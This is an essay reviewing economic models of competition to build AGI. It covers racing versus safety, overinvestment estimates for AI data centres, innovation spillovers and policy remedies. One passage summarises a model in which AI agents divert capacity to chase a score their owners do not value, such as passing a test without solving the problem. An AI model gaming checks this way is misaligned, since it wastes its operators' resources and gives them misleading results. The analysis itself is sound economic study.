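Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or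 not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Speed and safety do not always conflict in this model. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources brings AGI sooner and can also make it safer. One firm can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to be careful. But in Gan's model, when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way to it.

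All of this depends on whether the others will really race. Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward speed. If several cities are dragging in wooden horses that may be full of enemy soldiers, a city gains nothing by getting the biggest one through its gates first.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when two sides could agree to stop. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and q the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If both sides have paused, breaking the pause pays only when

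(1 − q) × W > q × D

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to build AI while the other is pausing once the risk q exceeds 10%. The difficulty is that each side must be sure the other has paused. If one side is already racing, the other is still better off joining in, for the same reason as in Tan's model. So a severe enough danger can sustain a pause, but it may not stop a race that has already begun.

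Competition can also make firms release AI too slowly. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing early wins customers, but it also reveals whether the system is safe, which helps the other firm judge its own system because the two probably share the same flaws. If private tests are reliable, an early release reveals little more, but both firms may still rush to avoid coming second. If the tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first, and they release later than would maximize their joint profit. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so its finding about excessive delay applies to faulty products but not to an irreversible catastrophe.

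### Whether it matters who wins

Defenders of racing often say that what matters is who gets AI first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and then argues against it. On this view, whoever controls sufficiently powerful AI could take control of everyone else, for instance by military force, so one's own country should make sure it gets AI first.

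If that is true, society gains more from the better lab winning than from getting AI sooner. Suppose AI would be worth 100 a year under one lab's control and 80 a year under its rival's. Over ten years, a win by the better lab adds about 200, compared with 25 from having AI three months sooner. But this assumes the winner keeps control for all ten years. If the rival catches up after three months and both systems are in use from then on, it matters much less who was first.

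Some of what each side hopes to win is also only a transfer from the other. The game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the two sides together gain nothing, leaving aside the danger. A country that fears domination has good reason to care about such a transfer, but its rival has the same reason.

Each side also tends to think it is the better one. Two labs may each believe that their own victory would add 200 and spend accordingly, but at most one of them can be right. Hirshleifer's horse owners likewise paid for a race because each was sure of his own horse. A lab's high opinion of itself is not good evidence that it would use AI better, but an outsider may have good evidence that one side would, such as a government's treatment of its own citizens or a lab's safety record.

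Alexander thinks who wins the race matters mainly for safety. If somebody worked out how to make AI safe, he would want them to finish ahead of people who didn't care about safety. He worries much less about which politician or executive ends up in charge, because he expects superintelligence to create so much wealth that almost any ruler who wasn't a sadist would let people enjoy it. That seems too trusting of rulers whom nobody could remove.

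Even someone who thinks the winner's identity matters a lot should weigh that against the added danger of racing. Suppose the better lab stands aside and the worse one takes its time, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year. If both labs race and each is equally likely to win, AI is worth 90 a year on average if there is no catastrophe. Racing is better only if the risk of catastrophe stays below 20%.

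## What the winner gains, and how much of it comes from others

The argument against AI races also assumes that the winner gains much more than its short lead is worth to society, and that labs spend accordingly. The lead-time example can't show whether real labs do this, because its prize of 60 was invented. The best numerical support comes from *The AI investment race*, a paper that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published in July 2026. In it, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much where demand for AI responds less to its price.

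### A contest for a few dominant positions

Rungcharoenkitkul models firms that compete for a few dominant positions in the AI market. A firm that invests more raises its own chance of winning one and lowers its rivals' chances, but it has no reason to consider the harm to them.

A simpler contest with invented numbers shows how this leads to waste. Suppose a market will be worth 100 to whichever firm dominates it, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n firms compete and all reason in the same way, each spends

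100 × (n − 1) / n²

Four firms spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning 100, so it expects a profit of 6.25. If all four spent a tenth as much, their chances would be the same and they would save 67.5 in total.

In this example the spending does nothing for customers. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model it also pays for useful technology, so only part of it is excessive. Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that part by fitting the model to company accounts and to the deals that AI companies have disclosed. The baseline estimate of 1.5 is conservative. It doubles when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy only a little more AI when it gets cheaper. This is probably because a firm that adds capacity then mostly takes customers from its rivals, whereas with more elastic demand the extra capacity would find new uses.

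According to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, the five largest operators of data centres will spend over $1 trillion on AI from 2025 through 2026. If the 1.5 figure applied to all of that spending, about $330 billion would be excessive. The loss to society would be smaller, because the extra data centres would still have some value, though less than they cost.

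The BIS chapter also finds that competition reduces the industry's total surplus, meaning its payoff minus its investment costs, and could make that surplus negative. In the simple contest, the four firms together invest 75 to compete for a market worth 100, which leaves them 25. If the market then turns out to be worth only 60, they lose 15. Rungcharoenkitkul adds that debt makes such a loss worse. AI hardware has few other uses, so firms that must sell it in a hurry get poor prices. AI companies also own stakes in one another, so one company's failure can spread to others.

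The overspending in this model comes from rivalry for a prize, as in Loury's patent races. Nobody profits from trading on news before others hear it, so the estimate supports the argument about AI races but doesn't test Hirshleifer's theory. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the winners take most of the market, which investors seem to believe. According to The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, they think the first firm to build AGI could earn unimaginable returns, and that anyone who spends cautiously might as well not spend at all.

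In *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), Funcas is less sure that there will be one winner. It compares AI to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed. If second and third place are also profitable, a firm has less reason to outspend its rivals. But Funcas expects only companies that can sustain massive investment to compete at all, which is similar to a contest for a few dominant positions.

### Overbuilding without a race

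Firms might build too much AI capacity even if none were trying to beat the others. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents pursue the firm's profit, but also a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, so they divert some capacity from useful work. The more capacity they divert in total, the more likely an event that destroys part of everyone's income becomes.

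In Pinter's numerical example, firms keep building capacity until one more unit brings its owner only what it costs, 0.200. Society gains only 0.141 from that unit. The best level of capacity for society is about 86% of what firms build, so they overbuild by about 16%.

The difference between 0.200 and 0.141 has three causes:

- When all firms expand, they bid up wages. This makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more.
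- A higher risk of a common loss lowers the expected income from useful work but not the test score, which increases diversion again.
- The loss itself becomes more likely.

A single firm ignores all three because its own effect on wages and risk is tiny. If owners could prevent diversion, private and social returns would be equal.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose makers of consumer devices install more AI. They produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in software then pays better, so agents there divert less. In one such example, a small expansion raises welfare if it happens in one industry but lowers it if it happens in the other. Pinter's model has no winners, so it can't support the claim that winners profit at their rivals' expense, but it does give a reason to worry about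 the amount of AI capacity.

### How little innovators usually keep

The evidence from other technologies points towards too little research. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American producers captured about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators captured about 7% at first, but competition then eroded their profits. Nearly all the benefit went to customers through lower prices.

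Nordhaus thought investors in the 1990s had overlooked how small a share of the benefits companies keep. In his example, the "new economy" of computers and the internet made up 5% of output, and its productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year, adding about $75 billion a year in social benefits at first. If the companies could keep 90% of the benefits, their value should rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in share prices from 1995 to 2000. If they kept 2.2%, their value should rise by only about $150 billion. He called the mistake the alchemist fallacy, because an alchemist who learned to make gold would be rich only until others learned it too and gold became cheap.

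It is tempting to conclude that AI labs must be underpaid as well. But the 2.2% is a share of everything an innovation is worth, and a lab with a close rival can't take credit for all of that. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 a year and people use it for 20 years. Its total value is 2,000, and 2.2% of that is 44. If a rival would have delivered the same system three months later, the winner has added only 25, so even this badly paid innovator gains more than it contributes. If the rival would otherwise have earned the 44,

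break-even lead time = share kept × years of use

which is 0.022 × 20 = 0.44 years, or a little over five months. Nordhaus's estimate shows that innovators are underpaid for things nobody else would have made, but it doesn't show that labs a few months apart are underpaid for winning.

A better test would subtract what innovators take from their rivals. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) tried to do this in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, using data on American firms to separate two effects of a firm's research. The research helps firms that work on similar technology, which can learn from it, and hurts firms that sell similar products, which lose customers. To help identify cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives that led some firms to do more research than others. They found that the benefits outweighed the harm, and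 that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four. The review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) cites estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 spent on research.

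These findings can be reconciled with Rungcharoenkitkul's because they concern different kinds of spending. Bloom and colleagues measured spending on research, and other firms can use what a researcher discovers. Much of the spending in the AI boom goes to chips and buildings. A rival can copy a lab's training method, but it can't train its own models in the lab's data centre without paying. AI companies may therefore do too little research and build too much capacity at the same time. Research and capacity are hard to separate in practice, since AI researchers need computing power for their experiments.

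### Falling prices and fast imitation

AI labs may keep even less than earlier innovators did. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) reports that the price of the best AI collapsed in 2025, and attributes the fall to nearly equal competitors who kept spending to keep up with each other. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-source models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. A lab that must cut its prices as soon as others catch up has little time to profit.

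If rivals can copy the winner cheaply, the prize shrinks, which weakens the argument against races, but the lead also shortens, which strengthens it. If imitation cuts the winner's share in the formula above from 2.2% to 1%, the break-even lead time falls from 0.44 years to 0.2 years, about ten weeks. A lab three months ahead would then gain less than it contributes, but a lab one month ahead would still gain more. Research that spreads to other industries would lower the break-even point further.

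Some of what labs spend is also a transfer to suppliers rather than a loss to society. Funcas points out that companies selling computing infrastructure earn money whichever model wins. If a lab pays 40 for chips that cost 25 to make, the other 15 is profit for the chip maker. When suppliers' profits are high, less of the spending on the race may be wasted than appears from the labs' own accounts, although such profits also encourage suppliers to expand.

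### When every competitor expects to win

Labs and their investors spend according to what they expect to gain, so they may spend heavily on a small prize if they overestimate it. The fourth premise can therefore be true even when the third is false.

Hirshleifer's horse owners are an extreme case. If two of them split the $100 cost of the race, each pays $50 and expects to win $90 in bets, for an expected gain of $40. But betting only moves money between people, so society spends $100 on knowledge worth $5 and loses $95.

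Labs can make the same mistake. Suppose four equally good labs compete for a prize of 60. Each has a 25% chance, worth 15, so well-informed labs would spend at most 60 in total. If each believes it has a 50% chance, it will spend up to 30, and together they may spend 120. Their estimates add up to 200%, but this can happen without any one lab being unreasonable, as long as each thinks somewhat better of its own researchers than outsiders do.

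Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2020) studied this kind of disagreement in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*. In their model, investors agree about how well the industry will do but disagree about which firms will succeed. Each investor buys shares in her favourites, which raises prices and encourages more firms to enter. Only a fixed number of firms can produce, so if ten enter and there is room for four, six will fail however confident their investors were.

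They tested the model on more than a million patents that American public companies received from 1926 to 2010. They estimated each patent's value to its owner from the change in the company's share price in the days after the patent was approved. This value was 30% higher in bubbles, which they identified by sharp rises in an industry's share prices. The number of later patents citing the new ones rose much less, so the inventions were probably not much better.

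Investors also stopped worrying about competition during bubbles. A competitor's innovation normally reduces a company's share price, but this effect disappeared, even though the innovation took away as many sales as before. High valuations in a boom are therefore weak evidence that the winner's prize is large.

Haddad and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a treasure hunt. In 1686 William Phips raised money in England to search for sunken Spanish ships and found 34 tons of treasure. Between 1691 and 1693, inventors registered 17 patents for recovering things from the sea. Investors put large sums into new companies that were all searching for the same few wrecks, and the expeditions found some worthless cannons. AI differs in that the total gain is not fixed, and customers benefit even from systems that never make their owners rich.

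Governments may also overestimate what they would gain by winning. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country could build AGI first and still fail to dominate the others. If so, losing is also less frightening, since the losers may catch up. The paper also argues that racers underestimate how much racing would harm them. For example, a country that expects a rival to gain complete power over it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes.

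This argument is about national power, not profit, so it can't show that companies overestimate their future income. Nordhaus's alchemist is the better warning for companies. But investors can overspend without being overconfident. The investors in The Economist's account know they may be backing the wrong model, and keep paying because they believe moving slowly is useless.

### Taxes, joint projects and agreed limits

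The usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose the prize is 60 and a three-month lead is worth 25 to society. A tax of 35 on winning would leave the lab with 25, so it would race only if winning cost less than that. But if the lab's research also gives other industries 50 in benefits they would not otherwise have had, winning is worth 75 to society, and the government should pay the lab 15. A government would have to know both the length of the lead and the benefits to other industries to choose correctly between a tax and a subsidy.

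Haddad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about taxing new firms. If the government judges welfare by the average firm's actual prospects, the right tax depends on both the spillovers and the excess optimism, which can cancel out. When spillovers would otherwise leave an industry with too few firms, a bubble may make up the shortfall.

A tax on computing capacity would not directly discourage research. In Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in both, with the money returned to households, raises welfare in all 27 variations tried. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installation is worth only as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption. Charging only the industry whose expansion reduces diversion makes people worse off. In the one-industry model, moving a little spending from capacity to checking the agents' work also helps. These figures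 leave out rivalry, and including it would strengthen the case for a charge.

Another possibility is to change the prize. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a race in which every team pays its costs whether or not it wins. In this model, whether teams can win an intermediate prize before the end affects the quality of the resulting AGI. A government could perhaps use such prizes to reward safety instead of speed.

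A joint project would save more, because two labs that would each have spent 40 on the same system could spend 40 between them. But they would lose a second chance of success if the first approach failed, and customers would lose the competition that has been driving prices down. AI World cites research on British firms by Aghion and colleagues (2005), which found that innovation peaks when competitors are closely matched, and that a clear leader innovates less. A national project might not end the race. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to get AGI first.

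Labs or governments could also agree on limits. The main objection to acting alone is that the others will keep racing, and the simple contest for a prize of 100 supports it. Four firms spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. If one withdraws, it cuts its own spending by 18.75, but the remaining three each have a better chance of winning and raise their spending to 22.2. The total therefore falls only to 66.7, which saves society 8.3.

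*Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but argues that this certainty is implausible and that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to do so. It therefore recommends cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Its argument is stronger for two governments watching each other than for one lab among many, because a lab that withdraws mostly leaves a larger share of the market to the others.

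If all four firms halve their spending instead, each keeps its one-in-four chance of winning and together they save 37.5. But if one firm secretly raises its spending to 25 while the others keep the agreement, its chance of winning rises to 47% and its expected profit rises from 15.6 to 22.1. The others would need to detect the increase, which is probably easier for large data centres than for research.
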